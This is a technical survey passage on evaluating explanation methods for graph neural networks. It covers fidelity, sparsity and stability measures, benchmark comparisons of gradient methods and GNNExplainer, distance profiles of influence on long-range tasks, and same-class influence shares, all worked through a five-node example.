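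Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also give conflicting results when two nodes provide the same evidence. Suppose the output is 1 if a word occurs in b or c, and both contain it. An explanation that names only b has a comprehensiveness of 0, because c still contains the word when b is removed. Its sufficiency is also 0, the best possible score, because b alone is enough to produce the output. Judged by comprehensiveness, b seems irrelevant, and the sufficiency score doesn't show that c alone would also have been enough.

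Papers also differ in how they score explanations that make the model more confident. Deleting a and d from the example leaves t, b and c and raises the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.85, which gives a sufficiency of −0.24. Rathee and colleagues and Longa and colleagues treat lower values as better, so this explanation would score better than one that reproduced the original probability exactly. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, take the absolute value and would count the same result as an error of 0.24. Pereira and colleagues measure the change in accuracy, which is zero here because the class is still A.

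Longa and colleagues don't use comprehensiveness for node classification, because removing the explanation may remove the target node itself. The walk ranks the target node t first, so t would be the first node removed. Zeroing the words instead keeps t in the graph.

**Sparsity** measures how small or concentrated an explanation is. It can be measured as the fraction of items selected. Rathee and colleagues use entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the scores divided by their total, because it also works for explanations that give every node a weight. Lower values mean more concentrated scores. In the example, the entropy is 1.46 for the walk and 1.20 for the absolute contributions, compared with 1.61 if all five nodes had equal scores. An explanation that put all its weight on t would have an entropy of zero, the best possible value, even though t contributes nothing.

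**Stability** has two meanings. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how closely a method's scores agree when the method is run twice on the same input. Each list of scores is scaled to length 1, and half the distance between the two lists is subtracted from 1. Any method without random steps therefore has a stability of 1.00, whether or not its scores are right. Even if every edge score were an independent random number between 0 and 1, two runs over many edges would have a stability of about 0.65.

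The other meaning is that small changes to the input should leave the explanation unchanged. But giving b the words of d changes the prediction at t to B without changing the random-walk scores. This stability is a fault because the reasons for the prediction have changed.

Researchers can test an explanation method more directly by building a graph in which a known pattern, such as a house of five nodes, determines the class, and checking whether the method finds the pattern. This assumes that the model relies on the pattern. Longa and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a random graph had one, two, or at least three stars attached. When they gave the networks only the stars, without the random graph, every network chose the class for three or more, even for a single star, so the stars alone were not enough to produce the correct prediction. In another of their datasets, a node's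 class can depend on the absence of infected nodes within two steps, so no small set of nodes is the right answer.

### Input times gradient in the 2026 benchmark

The most recent comparison, by Nerini and colleagues, covers eight explanation methods and about two million explanations. It does not require data with a known correct explanation planted in it. For node classification, they trained two-layer GCNs and attention networks on Cora, on a graph of GitHub users, and on a synthetic graph. They explained the same 100 targets with every method and scored words and edges separately.

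The test removes edges one at a time in order of score, and for words it replaces values with those of a typical node from another class. It stops when the predicted class changes or after 100 edits, and the number of edits is the *effective compactness*. The second measure, *pertinence*, is the share of steps at which the output has fallen further than under a random order. A random order should score about 0.5, or less if there are many ties, which count as failures.

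Zeroing whole nodes in the example gives a pertinence of 0.8 for absolute contribution, 0.6 for personalised PageRank and 0.4 for the two-step walk. The highest possible score, which comes from starting with b, is only 0.8 because one random order in five also starts with b.

| Method | Pertinence, words | Pertinence, edges | Word changes needed | Edge removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
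| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Plain gradient (saliency) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are variants of the gradient that suppress negative signals, and GraphMask learns which messages it can erase. Input times gradient and integrated gradients score best on all four measures. Their results are nearly identical, as expected, since the methods are closely related. Integrated gradients takes about a hundred times as long, so Nerini and colleagues recommend input times gradient for most tasks.

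The plain gradient does much worse on words, probably because it gives high scores to words that a document doesn't contain. In the example, the first word has the largest derivative at t, but t doesn't contain that word. If the replacement node doesn't contain it either, the change has no effect. Input times gradient gives every absent word a score of zero.

This reason can't explain the difference on edges, because multiplying the gradient by the input changes nothing if every edge enters the model with a weight of 1. The likely cause is that saliency maps usually take the absolute value of the gradient, so edges that oppose the prediction rank as high as edges that support it. Removing the opposing edges raises the output, just as removing *a* raises the margin at *t*.

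Nerini and colleagues attribute the success of gradient methods to their access to the model's internal weights, and write that GNNExplainer lacks this access. But GNNExplainer also uses gradients through the model to adjust its mask. GNNExplainer's word scores are nearly as good as the best, while its edge scores are barely better than random, so access to gradients is not enough to explain the ranking.

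The number of edge removals also varies widely across models and datasets. Its standard deviation is between 22 and 29 for every method, larger than the difference of about 6 between integrated gradients and GNNExplainer. The benchmark includes only methods that score both words and edges, handle all its tasks and have an open-source licence. This excludes PGExplainer (which trains a network to predict edge masks), SubgraphX (which searches for important subgraphs) and GNN-LRP. The benchmark's own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to check.

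The benchmark leaves node influence largely untested. For neighbouring nodes, it gives each word its highest score at any neighbour, then replaces that word at all of them together. A method that confused one neighbour with another could therefore still do well on words if it chose the right ones. The edge test depends more on which neighbour matters, but it evaluates scores for edges rather than nodes.

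### Earlier verdicts on gradients

Gradient methods scored lowest on citation graphs in the 2022 benchmark by Rathee and colleagues. The test keeps each word in proportion to its weight in the explanation and fills in the rest with random values from the data. Fidelity is the share of random fillings that leave the prediction unchanged. For a GCN on Cora, fidelity was 0.97 for Zorro, a search method that selects whole words and nodes, 0.71 for GNNExplainer, and 0.45 for integrated gradients. The plain gradient and input times gradient both scored 0.15, the same as an explanation that kept nothing.

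That exact match suggests a problem with the size of the weights. The test mixes original and random words the same way GNNExplainer's feature mask does, so it suits that method, but gradients have no natural scale between 0 and 1. A method could rank the words perfectly, but if it gave the most important word a weight of 0.01 and every other word 0.001, the model would receive almost only random values.

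A second test in the same benchmark uses only the order of the scores, and its result is the reverse of the first. Rathee and colleagues turned film reviews into graphs of words and classified them as positive or negative. They removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the nodes, or kept only those nodes, and averaged the results. With a GCN, the plain gradient did well, with a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.39. GNNExplainer scored 0.56 and −0.01, which means that the prediction became much weaker when only its top nodes were kept but did not weaken when they were removed.

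The tests differ in scale, and the second also concerns whole graphs and scores nodes instead of words. Rathee and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer is at a disadvantage because it learns its masks for words and structure together, while the test uses only one of the masks.

Longa and colleagues compared twelve methods on eight architectures and found that gradient methods worked better for node classification, while methods that change the input were better at finding the planted pattern in whole graphs. They suggest that a prediction about a whole graph may need a less local explanation. Their node tasks used two designed datasets, and they kept only networks with at least 95% training accuracy. They also dropped any explanation whose largest and smallest weights differed by less than 0.001, and ranked each pairing of method and network by the class it explained best. A method that often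 returned nearly equal weights would therefore be penalized little. These choices help show how well a method can perform at its best, but they make the results a poor guide to how often it fails.

Pereira and colleagues did not include gradient methods in their fidelity tests, and the methods they did test had similar results on the citation graphs. When each explanation kept half of the nodes on Cora, accuracy fell by 0.014 with GNNExplainer and by 0.000 with both DnX and FastDnX. On PubMed, it fell by 0.006 with GNNExplainer, 0.010 with DnX and 0.005 with FastDnX. Without a random selection of the same size for comparison, these small losses might mean only that half of a neighbourhood is usually enough to preserve accuracy.

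The differences were clearer on Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of trust ratings between traders, where accuracy fell by 0.148 with GNNExplainer, 0.012 with DnX and 0.004 with FastDnX. On a synthetic graph of trees and cycles, the reported fall for GNNExplainer is −0.81, which by definition would mean that using only the explanation raised accuracy by 81 percentage points. A model that already classifies at least 95% of the nodes correctly, as Pereira and colleagues report for most of theirs, cannot improve by that much.

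### Unfamiliar graphs and retraining

Fidelity tests also run the model on graphs unlike those in its training data, and Amara and colleagues found signs that this distorts the results in whole-graph classification. They compared explanation methods with the planted answer, its exact inverse and random scores.

On a dataset made from handwritten digits, the inverse, which by definition selects the wrong edges, had by far the best fidelity. On one synthetic dataset, random scores came first. In five of the six datasets, the three best methods changed depending on whether the test deleted the other edges or gave them a weight of zero. Unfamiliar graphs may not explain the first two results, since the model might not have used the planted answer. The third result is harder to explain that way, because the explanations and the model were the same in both tests.

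To remove the effect of unfamiliar graphs, Amara and colleagues delete the top-scoring fraction s of the edges from all training and test graphs, continue training the model on the reduced graphs, and then measure its accuracy. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy, so it is high if the model can't manage without the deleted edges. A second score rewards methods whose first edges do the most damage:

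$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{s=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8}(1-s)\,\big[\text{GInX}(s+0.1)-\text{GInX}(s)\big]$$

On this test, Amara and colleagues report that most methods were no better than random, and that GNNExplainer did better than gradient methods. This test and the 2026 benchmark measure different things, so their results only appear to contradict each other. Continued training lets the model learn to use other evidence, so this test measures whether the deleted edges contained information that the remaining edges don't.

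Suppose the original model relied on b, and c contained the same word. If b's evidence were deleted, the retrained model could learn to use c, and its accuracy might not fall. A correct explanation of the original model would then get a poor score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide each other's importance in this way. A model could also learn to predict the class from the gap a deletion leaves, for example if a method removed a house-shaped pattern from every graph of one class.

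Other remedies leave the model unchanged and try to make the altered input more realistic. Rathee and colleagues draw random replacement values from the data, which they say keeps the altered inputs within the original distribution. That claim is too strong, because a document with half its own words and half random ones may not resemble any real document. Nerini and colleagues take replacement values from an actual node, the most central member of the other class. If that class contains several distinct groups, this node may be far from the target's nearest alternative, and the replacements then mix words that rarely occur together. The drawback of NICE, which adds noise to messages, is that losses were low even for randomly chosen edges.

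### Baselines that use only the graph

None of these remedies shows how much of a method's success comes from choosing nodes close to the target. Measuring this requires a structural baseline, which most of the benchmarks lack. Nerini and colleagues compare methods with random orders, Rathee and colleagues include an empty explanation, and Amara and colleagues use random, correct and inverted scores. Pereira and colleagues, the exception, ranked nodes by the entries of $\tilde A^3$, the third power of the GCN's matrix of averaging weights, which amounts to a three-step walk without the final rescaling. This baseline uses no features or trained weights.

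The comparison used six synthetic graphs with planted patterns. The table gives the percentage of the pattern's nodes that each method found when explaining the predictions of a three-layer GCN.

| Graph | $\tilde A^3$ | Best explanation method | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 99.9 | 99.6 (FastDnX) | 77.5 |
| BA-Community | 98.1 | 95.4 (FastDnX) | 64.7 |
| BA-Grids | 99.9 | 93.9 (FastDnX) | 89.2 |
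| Tree-Cycles | 95.9 | 94.1 (PGMExplainer) | 77.2 |
| Tree-Grids | 90.4 | 86.8 (PGMExplainer) | 71.1 |
| BA-Bottle | 99.9 | 99.8 (FastDnX) | 73.3 |

The baseline beat every explanation method on all six graphs. Another research group had doubts about these datasets and designed alternatives. On two of those, the baseline also reached 93.0% and 99.6%, close to FastDnX's 94.0% and 99.5%.

Pereira and colleagues attribute the result to the number of links each node has. In most of the graphs, nodes in the pattern have different numbers of links from the rest, so a ranking based on these numbers can find the pattern without using the model. The pattern is also small and connected, so the correct nodes are near the target, where a short walk spends most of its time. The baseline did slightly worse on the tree graphs, where the numbers of links overlap more.

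Distance also matters in the Bitcoin tests. PGMExplainer fits a simple probabilistic model to the effects of changing nodes. On Bitcoin-Alpha, 87.3% of its top three nodes were correct when it was restricted to the target's direct neighbours, but this fell to 67.0% when it could choose from nodes up to three hops away. DnX, however, did slightly better with the wider choice.

Nearness can also predict importance in a real model. In the five-node model, the walk ranks the nodes almost correctly if w · x, the weighted sum of a node's words, is about the same size at every node. It misranks t because t's only word has zero weight. Replacing that word with the first one, without changing the graph or the model, would change t's contribution from 0 to 39/36 and raise the rank correlation between the walk and the absolute contributions from −0.15 to 0.87.

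Homophily can strengthen this effect. When linked documents share a class and contain similar words, the contributions of nearby nodes tend to have the same sign, so removing the closest nodes also lowers the margin. A walk could then do well on both forms of fidelity. Its score would show that the model relies mostly on nearby nodes, but not that the walk can identify which nodes the model relies on. An explanation method needs to beat the walk on the same targets to show that it draws on the trained model, preferably including targets where nearby nodes have contributions of opposite sign.

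### Conflicting criteria of faithfulness

Better baselines still leave a choice between measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They consider comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third criterion, infidelity, which treats an explanation φ as a forecast. If the test subtracts I from the input x, the explanation forecasts that the score s will fall by φ · I. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

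$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\varphi\cdot I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

The five-node model shows how such a reversal can happen. Because the model is linear, the gradient predicts every change in the margin exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Input times gradient gives absent words a score of zero, so it predicts no change if t gains the first word, although the margin would rise by 39/36. The gradient therefore has lower infidelity if the test adds words. But if each method's top node is the one with the largest absolute score, the top node is t for the gradient and b for input times gradient, and b has the higher comprehensiveness. If the test only removes words that are present, both methods predict every change exactly and have an infidelity of zero.

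Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither criterion is wrong, because the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation means. They describe each criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Anyone choosing a criterion should justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. The framework covers explanations that score or select input features in any prediction model and was not designed for graphs. It does not cover tests that retrain the model, such as GInX-Eval.

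Their main case is the notice that lenders in the United States must send after refusing credit, stating the principal reasons. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. The Shapley ranking suits a notice that divides responsibility for the refusal, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know which correction would help most.

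The same distinction applies at t. Input times gradient is suited to finding which words led the model to choose A. The gradient is better for finding which added word would change the prediction most, even though the node it ranks first contributes nothing to the current prediction.

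## Measuring how far away the influence comes from

Adding up the influence scores at each distance from the target shows how far away the influence on a prediction comes from. Some tasks, such as predicting the properties of a large molecule, may depend on nodes many hops apart, and researchers have designed many networks to connect such nodes. A network's accuracy may improve for other reasons, so measuring the distance can test more directly whether the network uses these connections. The result depends on the model as well as the task.

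### From node scores to a distance profile

Bianchi defines the distance profile of a target v as the share of influence that comes from each distance r. If $p_v(u)$ is the influence of source u divided by the total, and d(u, v) is the number of hops between u and v, then

$$p_v(r)=\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)=r}p_v(u) \qquad\qquad R_q(v)=\min\Big\{r:\sum_{s\le r}p_v(s)\ge q\Big\}$$

The percentile range $R_q$ is the smallest radius that contains at least a fraction q of the influence. The mean range is the average distance, $\sum_r r\,p_v(r)$.

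In the five-node example, 13/36 of the two-step walk score at t lies at distance 0, 17/36 at distance 1 and 6/36 at distance 2. The mean range is (17 + 2 × 6)/36 = 29/36, or about 0.81 hops. The first two distances contain only 83% of the score, so the radius that holds 90% is 2. Other scores for the same target give different profiles:

| Score at t | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Mean range | 90% radius |
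|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step walk, or size of gradient | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Two lazy steps | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Personalised PageRank, return probability 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Absolute contribution | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 2 |

The contributions have the longest mean range because t's own words add nothing to the margin. A reported range is therefore meaningful only alongside the score used to compute it.

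The mean and the percentile can also disagree. If 91% of the influence came from the target itself and 9% from nodes 20 hops away, the mean range would be 1.8 hops, but the 90% radius would be 0. Neither number shows which nodes at a given distance matter. If all of c's influence on t shifted to d, at the same distance, the profile at t would stay the same.

### Deriving the mean range

Bamberger and colleagues derived the mean range from a list of requirements. They start with linear maps that take one number per node and return one number per node, so that the output at u is $\sum_v L_{uv}x_v$. They require four properties of the range at u:

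- Only influences that arrive at u count.
- If the output at u is a copy of the input at v, the range is the distance d(u, v).
- If two maps have no pair of interacting nodes in common, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
- Multiplying a map by a number α multiplies its range by |α|.

Exactly one formula has these properties:

$$\rho_u(L)=\sum_v |L_{uv}|\,d(u,v)$$

To prove this, they break L into simple maps, each of which multiplies one node's input by $L_{uv}$ and copies the result to one node's output. By the third property, the range of L is the sum of the ranges of these maps. The first property removes every map that doesn't end at u, the fourth takes out the factor $|L_{uv}|$, and the second gives the distance.

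This range grows with the number and strength of the interactions. Ten neighbours at distance 1, each with a weight of 1, give a range of 10. In the example, the absolute derivatives of the margin at t give a range of 4 × 29/36, or about 3.2, although no node is more than two hops from t.

Bamberger and colleagues therefore replace the last two properties with a rule for averages. If $L^1$ and $L^2$ have no interacting pair in common, the range of $\alpha L^1+\beta L^2$ must be the average of their ranges, with weights proportional to |α| and |β|. Taken literally, this rule contradicts itself, because doubling $L^1$ and halving α changes the weights but not the combined map. The rule works if both maps have the same total strength at u, and it then leads to the formula in their second theorem:

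$$\hat\rho_u(L)=\frac{\sum_v |L_{uv}|\,d(u,v)}{\sum_v |L_{uv}|}$$

A trained network is rarely linear, so they apply the formula to its Jacobian, the best linear approximation at a given input. With several features and outputs, the range is the expected distance of a source drawn at random from the influence distribution $I_u$ of Xu and colleagues:

$$\hat\rho_u=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim I_u}\big[d(u,v)\big]$$

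Averaging the range over all targets gives the range of the graph, which is 0.80 in the example, and averaging that over graphs gives the range of the dataset.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't justify every choice in this final measure. It doesn't show that the Jacobian is the right summary of a non-linear model, or that absolute derivatives are better than a Euclidean norm. It also doesn't specify which distance to use. Besides hops, Bamberger and colleagues use resistance distance, which treats each edge as an electrical resistor, so that several parallel routes bring two nodes closer together. The two distances are equal on a graph without cycles, such as the example, but can differ greatly on a densely connected one.

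### Predictions about whole graphs

If the model makes one prediction for the whole graph, there is no target node from which to measure distance. The first derivatives show how strongly each node affects the output, but not which nodes act together. Bamberger and colleagues use the second derivatives, which form a table called the Hessian. The entry for u and v shows how much a change at v alters the effect of a change at u. With y for the prediction and one feature per node,

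$$\hat\eta_u=\frac{\sum_v\left|\partial^2 y/\partial x_u\partial x_v\right|d(u,v)}{\sum_v\left|\partial^2 y/\partial x_u\partial x_v\right|}$$

This number measures something different from the range of a node prediction. If the prediction were the average margin over the five nodes of the example, it would be linear, so all its second derivatives would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. If the prediction were $(x_u-x_v)^2$ for two nodes ten hops apart, the range at u would be 5, because half of the total comes from the second derivative with respect to $x_u$ alone, at distance 0.

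The Hessian also requires a lot of computation for large graphs with many features. For their tests on molecules, Bamberger and colleagues instead measured the range of the node vectors just before the model combines them into one prediction. In a synthetic test, this range rose and fell with the Hessian range.

### Tests on tasks with a known range

The measure behaves as expected on simple tasks. Bamberger and colleagues compared three tasks on a grid graph: averaging all inputs exactly k hops away, averaging all inputs within k hops, and k rounds of averaging over neighbours. For each k, the first task had the longest range and the third the shortest. The range grew in proportion to k for the first two tasks and more slowly for the third.

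They then trained linear GCNs of different depths to reproduce five rounds of averaging on a line graph. This task has a true range of 1.33, although it draws on nodes up to five hops away. Deeper models came closer to the true range and had smaller errors, while shallow ones could not reach far enough. When they added a virtual node, an extra node linked to all the others, the model's range started too long and fell towards the true value during training.

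On this evidence, Bamberger and colleagues use the range of a well-trained model as an estimate of the range of its task. But the inputs in this test were independent random numbers, so a model could predict accurately only by using the right nodes. In many real graphs, nearby nodes have similar features, so a model can use information from closer nodes in place of distant information. A small error on such graphs is therefore weaker evidence that the model's range matches the task's.

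Real models also don't reach zero error, so Bamberger and colleagues compare several architectures on each task and check whether the ones with longer ranges perform better.

### Long-range benchmarks

The Long Range Graph Benchmark, published in 2022, has become the usual test for networks meant to use distant nodes. Its designers argued that its tasks depend on such nodes, citing the size of the graphs, knowledge of the subject, and the fact that graph transformers, in which every node can attend to every other, did better than message-passing models. Bamberger and colleagues note that later tuning of the message-passing models narrowed this gap considerably.

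Bamberger and colleagues measured ranges on three benchmark tasks. In VOCSuperpixels, models predict the class of each region in an image, and in the two Peptides tasks, they predict properties of whole molecules. On VOCSuperpixels, the message-passing networks had ranges of about two to three hops, and the models with global attention had ranges of about ten. Models with longer ranges performed better, so the researchers conclude that the task is long-range to some degree.

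The Peptides tasks showed the opposite pattern. The message-passing networks had a range of about one hop and performed well, while the models with global attention had much longer ranges and the worst results. On one Peptides task, GPS, which combines message passing with global attention, had a range of 19.1 hops. The average distance between two nodes in these molecules is 20.9 hops, so the model may have been giving nearly equal attention to all atoms. The two figures were also close on VOCSuperpixels, where GPS had a range of 9.2 hops and the average distance was 10.7, but there GPS was the best model. Global attention doesn't always lead to a long range, since a transformer trained on Cora learned a range similar to a GCN's.

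These correlations come from six architectures that differ in more than their range. Bamberger and colleagues acknowledge that later models with long-range connections improved on one of the Peptides tasks, and suggest that the way these models pass information may matter more than the distance. The same could explain GPS's success on VOCSuperpixels.

Adding a virtual node to a GCN gives a cleaner comparison, because the rest of the model stays the same. The virtual node lengthened the range on VOCSuperpixels, the Peptides tasks, Roman-empire and Amazon-ratings, but it improved performance considerably only on VOCSuperpixels. Performance improved little or not at all on the Peptides tasks. It did not improve on Roman-empire or Amazon-ratings, two graphs with low homophily, meaning that linked nodes often belong to different classes. A model with attention between neighbours did better than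 the GCN on both of these graphs, with almost the same range. Choosing better among nearby nodes seems to help on these two tasks, so a task with low homophily does not necessarily depend on distant nodes.

The choice of distance also affects the comparison. When distance was measured by resistance, all ranges on VOCSuperpixels were below 1, even for the transformers, because the many parallel routes in these graphs make distant nodes count as close.

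### Road networks with 16-hop labels

Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, built City-Networks, a dataset whose labels depend on distant nodes by design. It contains the road networks of Paris, Shanghai, Los Angeles and London, with between 114,000 and 569,000 junctions. For each junction, they found the distance to the junction within 16 hops that is farthest away by road. They sorted these distances into ten equal classes, which the model has to predict. The model receives each junction's location and averages for the roads around it, but not the road lengths or the 16-hop limit used to make the labels.

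All the models improved as their depth increased from 2 to 16 layers. On Cora and ogbn-arxiv, however, accuracy fell with depth. Adding layers also changes the model in other ways, so Liang and colleagues ran a second test that kept the depth at 16 layers and limited how many hops away each node could receive information from. The results agreed with those of the first experiment.

Range is measured in hops and averaged over target nodes. The measure sums the influence of all nodes at each distance rather than averaging it. In a grid-like network, the number of nodes at distance h grows in proportion to h, so averaging would make a single important node look weaker the farther away it was. Summing avoids this, but many distant nodes with tiny influences can add up to a large share of the total.

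| Model | Accuracy, Paris | Range, Paris | Range, Cora | Range, ogbn-arxiv | Range, Amazon-ratings | Range, VOCSuperpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exphormer | 55.1% | 5.71 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| GraphSAGE | 54.6% | 4.92 | 2.37 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.99 |
| GCN | 53.2% | 4.86 | 2.56 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 3.38 |
| GraphGPS | 52.1% | 8.18 | 2.65 | – | 6.86 | 7.14 |
| SGFormer | 52.0% | 3.75 | 3.21 | 1.21 | 2.46 | – |
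| GCNII | 51.3% | 3.62 | 2.76 | 3.50 | 1.79 | 2.60 |

Liang and colleagues report that each model had a longer range on the road networks than on the other graphs. For GCNII, though, the difference between Paris and ogbn-arxiv is small. The architecture affects range about as much as the data does. GraphGPS had a longer range on Amazon-ratings than the GCN had on any of the four cities. It also had by far the longest range of these six models in Paris, but only the fourth-best accuracy there.

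None of the ranges is close to 16, which is expected because even equal influence from every node within 16 hops would give a mean range of 11 on a perfect square grid. The ranges also depend on the settings. For a GCN on VOCSuperpixels, Liang and colleagues found a range of 3.4 hops, while Bamberger and colleagues found 2.3 with a different configuration. Ranges are therefore most informative for comparing the same architecture on different data, or models that differ in only one component.

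### Why repeated averaging spreads slowly

Bianchi distinguishes an output's receptive field, which he calls its *support*, from its *realised* profile, which shows how strongly the output responds to nodes at each distance. With repeated averaging, most of the influence can come from nodes much closer to the target than the farthest nodes in the support.

The difference is easy to calculate when the nodes form a line. Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, consider an endless line without self-loops, where each layer averages a node's two neighbours. After ℓ layers, the shares of influence are the binomial coefficients divided by $2^\ell$. With four layers, the target has 6/16 of the influence, the two nodes at distance 2 have 4/16 each, and the two at distance 4 have 1/16 each.

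The mean range is 1.5 hops with four layers, 3.1 with 16 and 6.4 with 64. Doubling the range takes about four times as many layers. This is because a random walk keeps turning back, so its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. With 16 layers, all nodes up to 16 hops away can influence the prediction, but those 12 or more hops away have only 0.4% of the influence.

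Bianchi proves a more general version for diffusion with restarts, which mixes the original features back in at every update, as personalised PageRank does. The neighbours' information has weight β and the original features have weight 1 − β. If the updates continue until nothing changes, the typical walk length is about 1/(1 − β), and the range is proportional to its square root. Stopping earlier cuts off the longer walks. With β = 0.99, the typical length is about 100, so 25 updates give only about half of the full range. In one of his copying tasks, stopping a trained model after 20 updates reduced the 90% radius from 23 hops to 7.

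The fourfold increase in updates applies to averages with non-negative weights on graphs where walks spread at this ordinary rate. Walks spread faster on some graphs, such as trees that keep branching. Bianchi also shows that Chebyshev filters, which combine positive and negative contributions from the same local steps, need a number of updates roughly proportional to the range. Finder and colleagues pass messages on both the original graph and coarser copies of it, where one step covers a greater distance.

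### Where distant influence is lost

Slow diffusion is only one reason a model may respond weakly to distant nodes. Bianchi distinguishes four places where distant information can be lost.

The *support limit* is the edge of the receptive field, which training cannot move.

The *approximation gap* is the difference between an ideal calculation and the finite one that replaces it. Personalised PageRank with a return probability of 0.2 has a mean range of 0.71 at t. Starting from the original features and stopping after two updates reduces the mean range to 0.62 and the share of c and d from 15% to 11%.

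The *alignment gap* is the difference between the trained model's profile and the one the task requires. A longer range helps only if it narrows this gap. For a task that depends on nodes within two hops, any influence from farther away is an error. The required profile is known in synthetic tasks but rarely in real ones, so Bamberger and colleagues had to infer it from performance. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model uses the right nodes at each distance.

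The *execution gap* arises when rounding or an unfinished numerical calculation changes what the trained model computes. Running two of Bianchi's models in 16-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic increased their errors but barely changed their ranges. In another model, which solves a system of equations at each prediction, stopping the solver early produced a bad approximation that greatly increased both the error and the measured range.

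Measuring a weak response to distant nodes therefore isn't enough to determine its cause. Researchers often attribute it to over-squashing, the loss of information when messages from many nodes pass through a few connections. Topping and colleagues' bound shows that poor connections can limit sensitivity, but a model may also make little use of distant nodes because the task doesn't require them. The derivatives can also be zero when distant nodes matter, as with the neuron that registers a word in either b or c.

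Changing one thing at a time can separate some of these causes. Running the same trained weights for more updates tests for an approximation gap, and repeating the calculation at higher precision tests for rounding errors. If distant influence remains weak after both tests and the nodes are within reach, the cause is more likely to be what the model learned, though that could still be the right solution for the task.

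## Using influence to explain which nodes are classified correctly

A distance profile treats all nodes at the same distance alike, although one may push the prediction towards the correct class and another away from it. Grouping influence by class suggests that a network may misclassify a node because most of the influence on it comes from nodes of other classes. Several studies have found that accuracy varies with where influence comes from. But accuracy also depends on a node's number of links, its distance from labelled nodes and the quality of its features, and these tend to vary with influence.

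### The same-class share

The same-class share of a target v is the fraction of the influence from other nodes that comes from v's own class. With $I_v(u)$ for the influence distribution at v and $y_u$ for the true class of u, it is

$$s_v=\frac{\sum_{u\neq v,\;y_u=y_v} I_v(u)}{\sum_{u\neq v} I_v(u)}$$

The sums leave out v because it always belongs to its own class, so including it would give a high share to any node that depends mostly on its own features.

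To test whether the share explains accuracy, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the share for every test node, with the same influence score and the same trained model throughout.
2. Sort the test nodes into groups by share and compare the accuracy of the groups.
3. Divide the nodes by number of links (their degree) and by local homophily, the fraction of a node's direct neighbours that belong to its class. Compare high and low shares only within these divisions.
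4. Repeat the comparison over several training runs, because a single run can misclassify a node by chance.

The formula uses the true classes, so it can help explain known errors but can't predict errors on nodes whose class is unknown.

The third step fixes the local homophily. In a one-layer network with plain averaging, this removes all variation in the same-class share, because all neighbours have equal weight and the share is exactly the local homophily. In a deeper network, it leaves only differences in the farther nodes and in the routes that lead to each source.

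In the five-node example, b and c are the other members of t's class, A. Together they account for 10/36 of the two-step walk score at t, and all the nodes other than t account for 23/36. Their share of the influence from other nodes is therefore 10/23, or 43%. Most of that influence comes from class B, but the model still correctly classifies t as A.

| Node | Class | Links | Local homophily | Same-class share | Score of A minus B | Correct? | Correct with w = (1, −1, 0)? |
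|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | A | 2 | 1/2 | 0.43 | 17/36 | yes | no |
| a | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | no | yes |
| b | A | 3 | 2/3 | 0.55 | 71/48 | yes | yes |
| c | A | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 17/8 | yes | yes |
| d | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9/8 | no | no |

The model chooses A for all five nodes, so it would be right about class A and wrong about class B whatever the shares were. The fact that the three nodes it gets right have the highest shares, and the two it gets wrong have a share of zero, is therefore not good evidence that the share explains the errors. Local homophily also ranks the nodes in the same order as the share, so we can't tell from this graph which of the two matters.

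### Why the share does not settle the outcome

The share counts how much influence comes from each class but ignores what the nodes of that class contribute. Let $e_u$ be the evidence in u's own words for the true class of v, which is w · x if that class is A and −w · x if it is B. In the linear model, the margin in favour of the true class is

$$m_v=I_v(v)\,e_v+\big(1-I_v(v)\big)\big[\,s_v\,\bar e_{\text{same}}+(1-s_v)\,\bar e_{\text{other}}\,\big]$$

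where the two averages cover the other nodes of v's class and the nodes of other classes, weighted by their influence. At t, the node's own evidence is 0, the same-class average is 3 and the other average is −1. The model therefore classifies t correctly whenever the share exceeds 1/4, and 10/23 is well above that.

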